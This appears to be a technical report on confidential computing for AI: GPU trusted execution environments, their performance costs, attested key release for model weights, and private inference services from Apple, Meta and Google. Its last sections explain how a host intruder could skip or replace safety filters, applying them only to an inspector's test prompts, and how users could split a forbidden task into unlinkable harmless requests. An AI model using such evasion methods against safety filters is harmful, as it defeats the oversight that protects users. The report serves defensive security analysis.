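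Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink traffic and lets an operator divide an eight-GPU server into groups of one, two, four or eight. Yin and Wang ran confidential workloads for two customers at once on a server with B300 GPUs, and each customer saw only its own two GPUs. But a program on the host, the Fabric Manager, sets up the groups and the routes between GPUs. A customer's CVM can't verify that program or the routes it sets, so the customer has to trust the host to group and connect the GPUs correctly.

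Engineers also hope to remove the staging buffer. A standard called TDISP would let a CVM give a verified GPU access to its private memory, with encryption built into the PCIe link. Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for the Blackwell system they tested.

Rubin is the third generation. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack forms a single protected area from 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reported from the January 2026 launch that partners would start selling the platform in the second half of the year. The hardware studies described here tested only Hopper and Blackwell, so this description of Rubin's protection relies on NVIDIA's account.

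### Where the time goes

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's own computation. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, at 99.8% of normal speed. Delays occur when the CPU and GPU communicate, or when several GPUs exchange data.

Asad and Grunseid did the most detailed tests, on a server with eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload on the same hardware and disks, with and without the GPUs' confidential mode and Intel TDX.

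To generate one token, the CPU sends the GPU a series of small jobs. Submitting a job took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, because the commands pass through an encrypted channel. In a simulated token step with about 181 submissions, confidential mode raised the total time from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. With a CUDA graph, which records the whole series so that the CPU can submit it at once, the step took 2,500 microseconds normally and 2,589 in confidential mode.

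Real serving software often records only parts of the series. With vLLM, a widely used serving program, about 185 submissions remained per step. At 12 extra microseconds each, they should add about 2.2 milliseconds, close to the measured delay of 2.28 milliseconds. When vLLM ran Qwen3.5-9B on one B200 with a batch of eight requests, the protection reduced its output from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second, a loss of one third. Larger batches lose proportionally less because the extra time per step is about the same regardless of batch size.

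Confidential mode can also leave the GPU idle. SGLang, another serving program, normally copies each new token to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one, but in confidential mode the copy holds up the scheduler. Throughput fell by 38.9% with Qwen3-8B and 64 simultaneous requests. Moving the copy to a separate thread largely solves this. With that change and related patches, Qwen2.5-72B showed no measurable loss at up to 32 requests of a standard length, although the loss was still 6.5% with the worst mix of prompt and answer lengths.

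Yin and Wang saw a similar problem with vLLM on a B300 but traced it to a different operation. In one profile, 1,138 small copies to the GPU accounted for nearly all the lost time, and each took 44 times as long as usual. Switching off vLLM's attempt to overlap copying with computation recovered 57% of the lost throughput. The two studies used different GPUs and software versions, so both explanations may be correct for the systems tested. Both studies found that frequent small exchanges between CPU and GPU were the main cause of the slowdown on a single GPU.

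With several GPUs, NVLink encryption causes a slowdown that software patches can't remove. Asad and Grunseid found that it reduced bandwidth by 10 to 18%, depending on the type of transfer. The effect is greatest while the model reads the prompt, when the GPUs exchange a lot of data and must wait for it. MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs lost 14.4% of its throughput when answers were 256 tokens long, but about 3% when they were 2,048 tokens long. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss for the longer answers and kept 94% of the throughput. Training, which involves more traffic between GPUs, typically slowed by 10 to 13%.

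| Model and software | Hardware | Simultaneous requests | Metric | Change in confidential mode | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 1 B200 | 64 | Throughput | −38.9% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang | 4 B200 | 32 | Throughput | −1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang | 8 B200 | 32 | Throughput | −2.8% and −3.6% in two sessions | Asad and Grunseid |
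| Qwen3.6-27B, standard vLLM | 1 B300 | 128 | Throughput | −21.5% | Yin and Wang |
| Qwen3.6-27B, vLLM with overlap off | 1 B300 | 128 | Throughput, against the normal setting without confidential mode | −9.2% | Yin and Wang |
| Qwen3.5-397B, patched SGLang | B300 server | 4 to 256 | Throughput per GPU | −1.0% to −7.5% | NVIDIA |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TensorRT-LLM | 1 H200 | 1 to 64 | Time between tokens | +73.9% to +35.2%, falling as batches grow | Schambach and colleagues |

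NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, but only two of the 14 combinations of load and prompt length in its own results lost 2% or less. The provider Tinfoil (2026) reports a wider range on Blackwell. The delay between tokens grew by about 1% with software adapted to confidential mode, but more than doubled with few simultaneous requests. Most of these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing, and Yin and Wang's main results are from single runs. An operator should therefore measure the slowdown with its own model and software before planning for it.

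Large transfers over PCIe also slow down, which mostly affects start-up. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B onto a confidential B300 with vLLM's standard loader. They cut this to 8.4 seconds by sending the weights in parallel over several encrypted channels set up in advance. Users notice the slow transfers when a server keeps the KV cache of earlier conversations in CPU memory and has to copy it back. In one test of this, the wait for the first token grew from 405 to 935 milliseconds.

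### Other accelerators

Vendors also differ in which of the two designs they use. In a survey of public documentation from early 2026, elsiejang1 found on-chip confidential computing only in NVIDIA's GPUs.

Google's TPUv7 has a root of trust and checks its firmware at start-up, but the documentation shows no memory encryption. A Google representative confirmed at an October 2025 workshop that TPUs did not support confidential computing. Google Cloud offers confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs, and NVIDIA reports that Apple uses Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode on Google Cloud for part of Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI requests from Apple devices.

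Amazon relies on the Nitro system for its Trainium and Inferentia chips. Nitro isolates the machine and can attest its software before the weights are decrypted, but the survey found no on-chip memory encryption comparable to NVIDIA's mode. The customer has to trust Amazon, as with Nitro Enclaves.

AMD's SEV-TIO can extend an SEV-SNP CVM's protection to devices such as Instinct GPUs. It uses TDISP to authenticate the GPU and encrypt the link, but the GPU has no TEE of its own.

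The gaps matter to developers that use several kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. An intruder who wants the weights of a model deployed on all three needs to break into only the least protected one.

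## How are model weights unlocked only for an attested machine?

A model owner that rents servers has to put its weights on machines it does not control. It can encrypt the weights first, but the server that answers the clinic's request needs the key to decrypt them. To protect the key, a key management service (KMS) holds it and follows a policy of releasing it only to a TEE that has passed attestation.

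### The key release step by step

Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and Anthropic published a design for this in June 2025. The design allows for envelope encryption, in which the model owner encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with a second key that stays in the key management service (KMS). The owner can store the wrapped data key next to the encrypted weights, because neither can be decrypted without the KMS.

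Envelope encryption saves the KMS a lot of work. The KMS decrypts only the data key, which the TEE then uses to decrypt the model weights. A data key for AES-256, a standard cipher, is 32 bytes long, while the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each take up 140 GB.

Loading a model then takes five steps.

1. A program on the host starts the TEE and passes it the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key. The TEE has no network connection of its own, so programs on the host also relay its messages.
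2. The TEE opens a TLS connection to the KMS. The encryption runs all the way from the TEE to the KMS, so the host relays only ciphertext.
3. The TEE creates a new key pair and puts the public key in its attestation report. It sends the KMS the report and the wrapped data key.
4. The KMS acts as the verifier and checks the report. If the report satisfies the policy, the KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the TEE's public key and sends it back.
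5. The TEE recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The host handles every message but can't recover the data key, because the private key never leaves the TEE. Replaying an old report fails for the same reason.

The TEE also has to check that it has reached the real KMS. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an intruder on the host is well placed to intercept this connection if the TEE's software fails to validate certificates. An impostor could make the TEE load the wrong model by supplying a different key and doctored weights encrypted under it, though it would not learn the real data key.

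### How a stolen administrator account gets around the TEE

With a KMS, a thief can use the key without knowing it if the policy gives them permission.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a model owner that keeps everything in Amazon's cloud. The encrypted weights are in a storage bucket, and Amazon's KMS holds the wrapping key under a policy meant to allow decryption only by the approved TEE. An intruder who takes over the model owner's administrator account can find the bucket and see which KMS key protects the weights. Administrators can edit the key's policy, so the intruder adds a rule that lets the stolen account decrypt as well. The KMS then unwraps the data key on request, and the intruder downloads the weights and decrypts them on any computer.

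Anyone who can edit the KMS policy can in effect decrypt the weights without tampering with the TEE. The processor and the audited code still work as designed, and the KMS correctly applies the edited policy. The model owner therefore has to guard the right to edit the policy as closely as the key itself.

A careless policy has the same result without a break-in. It might allow requests from a machine that is not a TEE, accept a TEE in debug mode, or accept an old version of the software with a known flaw. Operators therefore need a way to withdraw access from retired versions.

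### Three places for the KMS

The example depends on where the KMS runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places.

| Place | Who could still obtain or use the key | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own KMS | The cloud provider; anyone who takes over an account that can edit the policy | Few, since some cloud services can already check TEE reports |
| A machine that belongs to the model owner | The model owner's administrators; anyone who breaks into that machine | The owner has to build and defend a KMS |
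| Inside the TEE | Anyone who can break the TEE or exploit its code | Keeping the key when the TEE restarts |

The cloud provider's KMS is the most convenient option, but using it means trusting the provider, which the TEE was supposed to make unnecessary. The provider has physical and network access to the KMS and could bypass its policies. If it also stores the encrypted weights, it has everything it needs to decrypt them.

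A model owner can instead run the KMS in its own building or with a different cloud company, so that the stolen Amazon account is no longer enough. An intruder who gains administrator rights on the KMS machine could still edit the policy there, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic go too far when they write that this setup eliminates that risk. The owner also takes on difficult engineering, because the KMS has to be reachable over an outside network, protect its keys and validate attestation reports correctly. If it checks signatures incorrectly, an intruder could run a malicious program in place of the approved one and still receive the data key.

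The strictest option is to run the KMS inside the TEE. The TEE generates the key and never releases it, so even the model owner's administrators can't read it. However, some TEEs based on virtual machines have no permanent storage and no way to regenerate the same secret after a restart. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key in the encrypted memory of a TEE that never shuts down. A crash would then destroy the key unless another TEE held a copy.

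The model owner can keep the KMS offline between loads, wherever it runs. A server needs the key only when it loads the weights, and may then answer requests for weeks. While the KMS is disconnected, an intruder can't get the key with a stolen account or a loosened policy, and has to wait for the next load, when the owner is more likely to be watching. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest this for particularly risky models, along with a log of every decryption. Recovery is slower, because a server that crashes can't reload its model until a person or an automatic system reconnects the KMS. Keeping the KMS offline also doesn't protect weights that a running TEE has already decrypted.

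The encrypted files need some protection too. A thief can keep them for years and decrypt them if the KMS key leaks or someone breaks the cipher. Reusing a key adds to the risk because a leak then exposes every copy encrypted with it. Ciphers also limit how much data one key can safely encrypt, and model weights are large enough for these limits to matter in practice.

### What the loader may contain and send

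The loader, the program in the TEE that decrypts the weights and runs the model, must not contain any of the model owner's secrets, because its image is normally not encrypted. The host has to store the image in order to start it, so an intruder can copy the file and easily find any key hidden in the code. Attestation wouldn't reveal the theft, because reading the image doesn't change its measurement.

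Everything secret therefore arrives after the KMS has checked the report. This includes the model's architecture, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the loader to work with many different models. Such a loader also needs fewer changes, so auditors have less new code to read.

The loader must also have no way to send the weights out, because a loader that leaks them would still pass attestation if the KMS policy listed its measurement. In the 2025 design, the TEE can communicate only through one predefined channel to the host, and an allow-list can restrict which services it reaches from there. Auditors check that only encrypted answers and necessary messages go through the channel.

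Even a loader without malicious code may have bugs. The host controls the other end of the channel, so it can send malformed data to the loader's TLS software or to the code that looks up network addresses. A bug in either could let the host run code inside the TEE, next to the decrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries that the loader needs. The TEE still needs a channel to send out answers, but limits on outgoing traffic can reduce how much an intruder could send through it.

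### RAND's two highest security levels

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, which Irregular's chief executive co-wrote, recommends its top two security levels, SL4 and SL5, for models whose theft would be especially dangerous. Both levels aim to stop attackers ranging from leading cyber-capable institutions to the most capable nation-states. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the report strongly recommends confidential computing at both levels, when it is available, and has three requirements:

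- The TEE includes protection against physical attacks.
- The TEE itself generates and stores the key that encrypts the weights.
- Auditors have examined the code in the TEE in advance and confirmed that it does not leak the weights, and the code is signed.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the key requirement effectively rules out any KMS outside the TEE, so a model owner that relies on Amazon's KMS would not meet it even with a perfect policy. The physical protection requirement is also hard to meet, since NVIDIA excludes probing of GPU memory from its threat model. At SL5, their report also recommends a team of experts to search for unknown flaws in every component that protects the weights, including the confidential computing hardware and software.

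Even when a model is served inside a TEE, it is usually trained outside one, so an unencrypted copy of the weights exists before the owner encrypts them. A thief could take that copy without needing a key from the KMS. The model owner can harden the training servers and destroy the unencrypted files once the encrypted ones are ready. Training the model inside a TEE too is more thorough, because then nobody, including the owner's staff, ever has direct access to the weights.

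### Closed models on a customer's premises

Key release also lets a vendor install a closed model in a customer's own building. The clinic might want this to keep patients' letters inside its network. Normally it would have to choose between an outside service, which sees the letters, and a model whose weights anyone can download. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference architecture, a detailed template for such systems, proposes confidential computing to protect both the letters and the weights.

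In NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the customer runs the host, and its operators can start and stop the CVM but are not trusted with the weights, the keys or the prompts. Any program that can access these, or intermediate data such as the KV cache, has to run inside the attested CVM.

In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model provider builds and signs the CVM image, encrypts the weights, and writes the policy for releasing the key. The customer prepares the hardware and starts the image. Once the processor, the GPU and the CVM's software have passed attestation, a key broker releases the model key into the CVM, and the service starts accepting requests.

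The provider also limits what can run alongside the weights. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* describes an image that contains the serving program and a few supporting parts, with remote login turned off. After any change to this software or its start-up settings, the CVM can't get the production key until someone has approved the new measurements. Without this rule, the customer's administrators could add a program that copies the weights. But urgent software fixes also have to wait for approval.

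In this design the KMS is also on the customer's premises, and it may be the weak point. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against letting anyone but the model owner control the KMS if only software policies protect the key, because whoever runs it could use it to decrypt the weights. The clinic's administrators would have the encrypted weights and the KMS in the same building. In NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, the model provider controls the policy for the model key and the customer controls the infrastructure. This division protects the provider only if the KMS is secure against the people who run the machine it is on.

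The implementation described there uses attestation and key management products from Fortanix, a security company. NVIDIA reports validating it on Dell servers, each with AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs. The same document lists "gaps to production readiness". For example, the standard packages of Ubuntu 24.04, a widely used version of Linux, don't include all the software a host needs to run either AMD's or Intel's CVMs, so operators have to install special builds or move to a newer version. A site with no internet connection also has to store NVIDIA's reference values for the GPU in advance.

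NVIDIA also has a version for Kubernetes that runs each group of containers in a small hardware-isolated virtual machine. A separate page, also titled *Reference Implementations*, lists this version as generally available and validated for production use in regulated industries. The documentation, including NVIDIA's *Limitations and Open Questions*, dates from June 2026. Validation means that NVIDIA has tested the design and considers it ready, but it doesn't show how many model providers have adopted it.

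### What developers have put into use

In *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a post that accompanied the 2025 paper, Anthropic wrote that it was building a system based on the design and was "still early in this work." Most of the serving software would run outside the trusted area, where engineers could change it often. A small loader on a separate virtual machine would decrypt the data and pass it to the accelerator. The loader would accept only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which requires several engineers to review the code. A keyserver would check the loader's attestation before releasing any keys.

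This system trusts more of the host than the paper does. Anthropic wrote that the features needed to share encrypted host memory with an accelerator were not yet well established, and that until they were, it would rely on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the data centre. An intruder who controlled the hypervisor might therefore be able to read the loader's memory, including the weights, after the keyserver had correctly released the key. The system also does not meet RAND's requirement that the TEE resist physical attacks. Anthropic was also considering keyservers run by other organisations, which would check the loader's code independently.

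Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes joint work with Tinfoil on shipping weights as encrypted container images, with the key released only after attestation. Red Hat presented this work as exploratory, not part of a supported product. Google got closer to a product in April 2026 with a preview of its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, which customers can run on their own sites (Enterprise AI World, *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Expand Partnership to Forward Agentic and Physical AI*). StorageReview's *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Expand AI Hypercomputer Platform at Next 2026* presents Gemini on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs as part of Google Cloud's expansion of confidential computing.

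Cohere, a Canadian model developer, sells a service that runs models in a CVM with an attested NVIDIA GPU. Cohere's *Model Vault* lists the encrypted version as available in the United States, with the European Union and Canada to follow. The service shows that a model developer can offer inference in TEEs commercially. It is weaker evidence that developers use key release to protect their weights, because its aim, according to Cohere's *Security Model*, is to hide prompts and answers from every party, including Cohere.

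The clearest report of weight protection in use comes from a vendor, NVIDIA. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* describes Dell and SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, using confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises. It also describes the speech-recognition company Deepgram doing the same for its voice models with Fortanix. NVIDIA doesn't say how many installations there are in either case or who controls the keys, so outsiders can't judge how well the weights are protected from the customer.

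In October 2026, NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, an option aimed at frontier developers. A customer rents a bare-metal server whole, without the provider's hypervisor. The developer runs and attests all the software itself, which NVIDIA says keeps the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, says that Cohere plans to add the option to its service. Google Cloud is extending its support to the A4X Max, a machine with GB300 GPUs. NVIDIA says OpenAI was already using A4X Max machines for some of its largest inference workloads in April, but this does not show that OpenAI had turned on their confidential mode.

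## How can a user check the server before sending a prompt?

In key release, a KMS checks the server before releasing the key to the weights. To protect the patient's letter, the clinic's software can run much the same check before sending it.

### From report to encrypted prompt

A private inference service adds a second layer of encryption inside the TLS connection that ends at the gateway, and only the TEE can decrypt this inner layer.

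Google Cloud's *Confidential AI model serving*, a worked example for developers, shows how a client gets the public key it uses to encrypt a prompt. Each program in a trusted execution environment (TEE) creates its own key pair at start-up. It publishes its attestation, which includes the public key, through a broker, a service that tracks the running servers. If the attestation is valid and the measurement matches published software, the client encrypts the prompt with that key. The private key is lost when the program's container stops.

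The client can also open a lasting session with the TEE. Google's *Don't Trust, Verify* warns that a hostile operator could copy one program's attestation and present it from another program. To prevent this, the TEE in the paper's design signs a value unique to the session, using a key whose fingerprint is in the attestation.

Gateways and load balancers, which spread requests across servers, still relay the prompt, but they handle only ciphertext. They can, however, learn the prompt's length. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review of a Google service for the security firm NCC Group, found that the service did not pad prompts or answers to hide their length. In some applications, the length could help an observer guess the text.

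### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers, called nodes, built on Apple's own chips. Each chip contains a Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that protects the node's keys. The nodes run a stripped-down operating system based on iOS and macOS.

The user's device puts the prompt, the choice of model and the settings into a request. The device encrypts the request for several nodes, and accepts a node only if Apple has certified the node's key and the node's measurements match a release in a public log.

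Processing is meant to be stateless, which means that a node uses the prompt only to answer it and then deletes the data. The node also regularly recycles the memory areas that handled the data. At every restart, the Secure Enclave chooses new random keys for the node's data storage and discards the old ones, so anything the software wrote there by mistake becomes unreadable. An intruder should therefore find no earlier prompts. *OpenPcc* points out that a server must wipe its KV cache too, because researchers have reconstructed prompts from one.

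Newer features complicate this rule. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) dates an update of Apple's security guide to July 7, 2026. According to that record, the guide's new contents list includes an agent that holds conversations and uses tools over a persistent connection, with "bounded cross-request state", which means some data outlasts a single answer.

Apple's staff also have no privileged access while a node is running. In most clouds, engineers can log in to a server during an outage, and so can anyone who steals their credentials. Apple left remote login and debugging tools out of its nodes. A node runs only programs on a list that Apple has signed, and nobody can add to the list while the node is running. Engineers receive a fixed set of logs and performance figures.

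### Keeping the operator from choosing a user's server

Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might still break into a few nodes. To read a particular person's prompts, the attacker would have to steer that person's requests to one of those nodes. Apple tries to prevent this by hiding who sent each request, an approach it calls target diffusion.

The device sends its request through a relay run by a company other than Apple, using a protocol called Oblivious HTTP. The relay sees the user's internet address but can't read the request. Apple's load balancer sees which model the request needs but not the address. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* names Fastly and Cloudflare as the relay operators and warns that they could collude with Apple to identify a user and route that user's request to a compromised node.

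The load balancer picks a small group of nodes for each request, and only those nodes can decrypt it. If it picked 20 out of 1,000 nodes at random each time, one compromised node could decrypt about 2% of requests, and the attacker couldn't choose whose. Apple says outsiders can test statistically whether the load balancer picks nodes fairly.

A device must also show that it is allowed to use the service, but an ordinary login would identify the user. Apple uses blind signatures, which let a server sign a token without seeing it. In the RSA version, the server publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. Its signature on a token m is m^d mod n, the remainder after dividing m^d by n. The device picks a random number r and sends m × r^e instead of m. The server signs this, which gives m^d × r mod n, and the device divides by r to get the signature, m^d mod n.

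A toy example uses n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, though real keys are hundreds of digits long. The device has the token 5 and picks r = 2. It calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 7. The server signs 7 and returns 28. The device halves this to get the signature 14, which anyone can check because 14³ leaves a remainder of 5, the token. The server handled only 7 and 28, so it can't link them to 5 and 14 when the device uses the token later.

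### What Apple opens to inspection

Apple publishes the measurements of all the code that runs on its nodes. It also promises to publish each software image within 90 days of its log entry or once the relevant updates are available, whichever is sooner. Researchers can run the software in a simulated node on a Mac and claim rewards for the flaws they find. Apple has published only part of the source code. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the published parts, which include the program that filters logs. Researchers have to study the rest as machine code, and they can't rebuild the images from source, as *OpenPcc* notes.

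Users have to take more on trust with the hardware. Apple photographs the components of each node in high resolution, seals the case and arms a tamper switch. Its teams check the node again at the data centre while an outside observer watches, and then Apple certifies the node's key. A user's device can check the certificate but not whether Apple carried out these steps. *OpenPcc* objects that the company running the service also vouches for the hardware.

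A newer part of the service partly addresses this objection. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run on Google Cloud, on machines with Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Attestation there relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data, so an attacker who stole one vendor's key would still have to defeat another vendor's check. Apple also keeps a ledger of the hardware that nobody can change without being detected.

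Apple treats the host's software as part of the trusted computing base in this version because it doesn't want to rely on the confidential virtual machine alone to stop side-channel attacks. Google and Apple built an open-source host system so that outsiders can inspect it, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026). Apple said in June that the full set of protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview.

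### How three other designs compare

Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users run AI on messages that Meta normally can't read, for example to summarise them. Google's Private AI Compute handles requests from devices such as its Pixel phones. OpenPcc is a research prototype built from hardware that anyone can buy. The Google column describes the service as of November 2025.

| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Meta Private Processing | Google Private AI Compute | OpenPcc prototype |
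|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple chips; Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs on Google Cloud | AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 | AMD SEV-SNP and Google TPUs | Intel TDX and one NVIDIA H100 |
| Who can inspect the code | Anyone, mostly as machine code | Researchers Meta considers eligible | Auditors Google admits | Anyone |
| Protection against targeting | Outside relay, blind signatures, small groups of nodes | Outside relay, anonymous credentials | Outside relays, blind signatures | None yet; relay planned |
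| What the public log records | Measurements of all code | Hashes of programs, models, system prompts and approved hosts | Hashes of server programs | No log yet |
| Operational data that leaves the TEE | Fixed logs and metrics | Approved log messages, counters, limited diagnostics | Redacted logs and crash data | None described |

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes a system in which the user's app does most of the checking. The app contains AMD's root key, a list of the oldest firmware versions it will accept, and the key that Cloudflare uses to sign log entries. It sends a nonce with each connection request. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that this protection was missing when the security firm first examined the system. Log entries for the basic system image expire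 after some weeks, and Meta issues a new list of withdrawn software every three hours, which makes it harder to bring back an old image with a known flaw.

Meta's servers don't keep a conversation between requests. The app sends the whole history each time, and the server has to process it again because it doesn't keep the KV cache.

Protection against targeting was harder to get right. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, including two ways that key changes could reveal a user's identity. An operator that gives one person a unique key can recognise every request that uses it. Meta now has Fastly distribute the keys for its relay and its anonymous credentials. Some features also connect directly to the chosen TEE, which can reveal the user's IP address to Meta. For these, Meta relies on random selection, a minimum number of candidate servers and a strict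 limit on retries, so that it can't keep rejecting servers until the user reaches a particular one.

In Google's service, the client relies on Google for much of the check. According to Anderson and colleagues, the app contains a public key whose private half stays in Google's key store. An internal system called Borg Prime checks a server's attestation and lets the server use the private key. The reviewers concluded that this protects users well against rogue employees, but that Google could still expose their data if it decided to "as a whole organization".

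Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the TPU platform as comparable to a typical trusted execution environment (TEE), but Google designs and builds those chips itself. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

Even with relays, the timing of requests can help identify users. A person who is the only user at a given moment is easy to identify, and Anderson and colleagues add that someone who regularly uploads large documents may stand out. They considered timing the most prominent privacy risk in Google's system, although heavy traffic makes it difficult to exploit.

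### OpenPcc's set-up and overhead

The OpenPcc prototype serves Llama-3 8B with vLLM. The client, the gateway and the model run in three virtual machines on one server, so the measurements leave out internet delays. An Intel service checks the evidence from the CPU and the GPU and signs one token covering both. The client then checks the signature, the token's contents and the hash of the TEE's public key.

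Getting a token takes about 2,032 milliseconds, and the client's checks take 1.53. Many requests can share a token, so these steps add an average of 2,032/N + 1.53 milliseconds per request when N requests share one. The average is higher on a quiet server, where fewer requests share each token. It is 21.9 milliseconds at 100 requests per token and 3.6 at 1,000.

*OpenPcc* compares the full system with the same serving software on the same machine without TDX or the GPU's confidential mode. Across 16 combinations of prompt length and batch size, the full system increased the wait for the first token by a median of 6.73%. The largest increase was 28.9%, for a single 32-token prompt that gave the GPU little work. After the first token, output slowed by a median of 3.78%.

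The prototype's security is incomplete. The paper rates the design as fully meeting its goals for user anonymity and reproducible builds, but the relay and reproducible image needed to meet them are still future work. The client also accepts a processor whose firmware status is "OutOfDate", so a server with a known vulnerability could pass the check.

### A dishonest build for one customer

Suppose an operator publishes software that does not save prompts, then builds a second image with an added line that saves them. The operator signs this image with its usual key and tries to run it only for the clinic's requests.

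The clinic's client can't detect the second image by checking the signature, because the key is genuine. Attestation alone doesn't help either if the client gets its reference values from the operator, which can send a value that matches that image.

A client that also requires a log entry is harder to fool. If the operator doesn't log the second image, the client refuses to send the letter. If the operator does log it, the client sends the letter, but the entry remains as evidence and researchers can look for the image behind it. Under Apple's rules, they might wait up to 90 days for that image. The entry would eventually let them expose the operator, but too late to protect the first letters.

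The operator might instead show the clinic a false log, and observers would have to compare copies to catch it. Meta could forge a log only with help from Cloudflare, which signs the entries. But Meta's log is not a Merkle tree, so outsiders have to trust Cloudflare not to remove or alter an entry.

Relays and blind signatures make it hard for the operator to tell which requests are the clinic's. If it can't, it has to run the second image on enough servers to catch them by chance, and many other customers would then receive attestation reports for that image. WhatsApp users can save such evidence by turning on a report, off by default, that records the attestation and log signature for each request.

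The four designs would not all detect the second image. Apple's and Meta's clients would reject it if it wasn't in the log. In Google's 2025 design, Borg Prime could approve a modified server that copied out user data. Anderson and colleagues say only the relay would then protect a targeted user. The checks listed for the OpenPcc client include MRTD but not the run-time registers, so an image with the same firmware and a different serving program might pass.

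An operator could also change the model's instructions without changing the programs. Meta logs a hash of each system prompt but keeps the text private, so researchers would see that a prompt had changed but not how. New instructions could tell the model to put details from a conversation into web searches, which leave the TEE unencrypted. Meta allows at most five searches per prompt, each up to 100 characters, so no more than 500 characters per prompt could leak this way. Users can see each search in the app and can turn the feature off.

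None of these measures works if the operator gives the clinic an altered client that skips the checks. Apple, Meta and Google write both the client and the server software, and NCC Group's review of Google's service did not cover the phone apps. Someone would have to examine the clinic's copy of the app to find the change.

### Running a service when nobody can read the prompts

Operators of ordinary services can investigate abuse by reading suspicious conversations and tracing them to an account. When operators can't read prompts or identify users, they have to run abuse checks inside the TEE. In Google's service, separate protected servers check each answer against company policy before it returns to the user. Meta classifies prompts with models that run inside TEEs, and hides the amount of traffic to those models because it could reveal the result.

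These filters can't replace an investigator who looks at many requests together. Anderson and colleagues found that Google can't tell whether two requests came from the same person, so someone could split a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests that it couldn't link. If the operator later discovered this, it would have no old prompts to search for other cases.

Operators can still limit how much each person uses the service, because the server that signs tokens can identify the device requesting them. These limits depend on the device keeping its keys safe. Anderson and colleagues warn that someone who extracted the keys from a phone could send unlimited requests to Google's service, although they thought this would probably not be worth the effort. Attackers may also steal the tokens themselves, and *OpenPcc* cites a 2026 paper on stealing them from Apple Intelligence.

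Debugging becomes slower too. An engineer can't log in to a failing server or read the prompt that made it crash. Meta exports only log messages that match an approved list, and the list is part of the measured image. This protects users from accidental logging, but it also blocks unexpected error messages, which may be the ones an engineer needs. Changing the list requires a code review and a new image. Meta allows unrestricted logging only while a server is starting, before it has the key it needs to receive prompts. It also provides a diagnostic tool that limits how often engineers can request certain data.

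Google turned off core dumps, the copies of memory that programs normally save when they crash. NCC Group found that the crash tool still showed programs' error output, which could contain user data if a program wrote it there. Google replied that its software removes variable text from such messages and that it tests for mistakes, but it couldn't rule out bugs.

An article from the Cloud Security Alliance on a separate standard, also named OpenPCC, argues that prompts are safe from a subpoena only if they are never stored. A court could still order an operator to collect future prompts. Anderson and colleagues think a court order is the most likely way that Google and a relay company would end up working together to identify a user. They expect that even this would be detectable under Google's plans for attestation that outsiders can inspect.

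## Can attestation show that a safety filter ran?

A company that relies on safety filters may have to show outsiders that the filters run, because an intruder on the host can skip, loosen or replace any filter that runs as ordinary software.

Model weights and prompts mainly need secrecy, while enforcement code mainly needs integrity, which means that nobody can change or bypass it. An intruder who reads the filter's code can practise getting past it, but the filter still works. If the intruder changes or bypasses the filter, it no longer protects anyone, and ordinary users notice nothing. An inspector could test the service by sending forbidden requests, but an intruder who recognises the inspector's prompts can apply the filter only to those.

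### Where the filter has to sit

Putting the filter in a TEE doesn't help if the host can bypass it. If the filter runs in a TEE but the model runs in an ordinary virtual machine, the host can send the model's reply straight to the user. The filter's attestation report would still be valid, because nobody has altered the filter.

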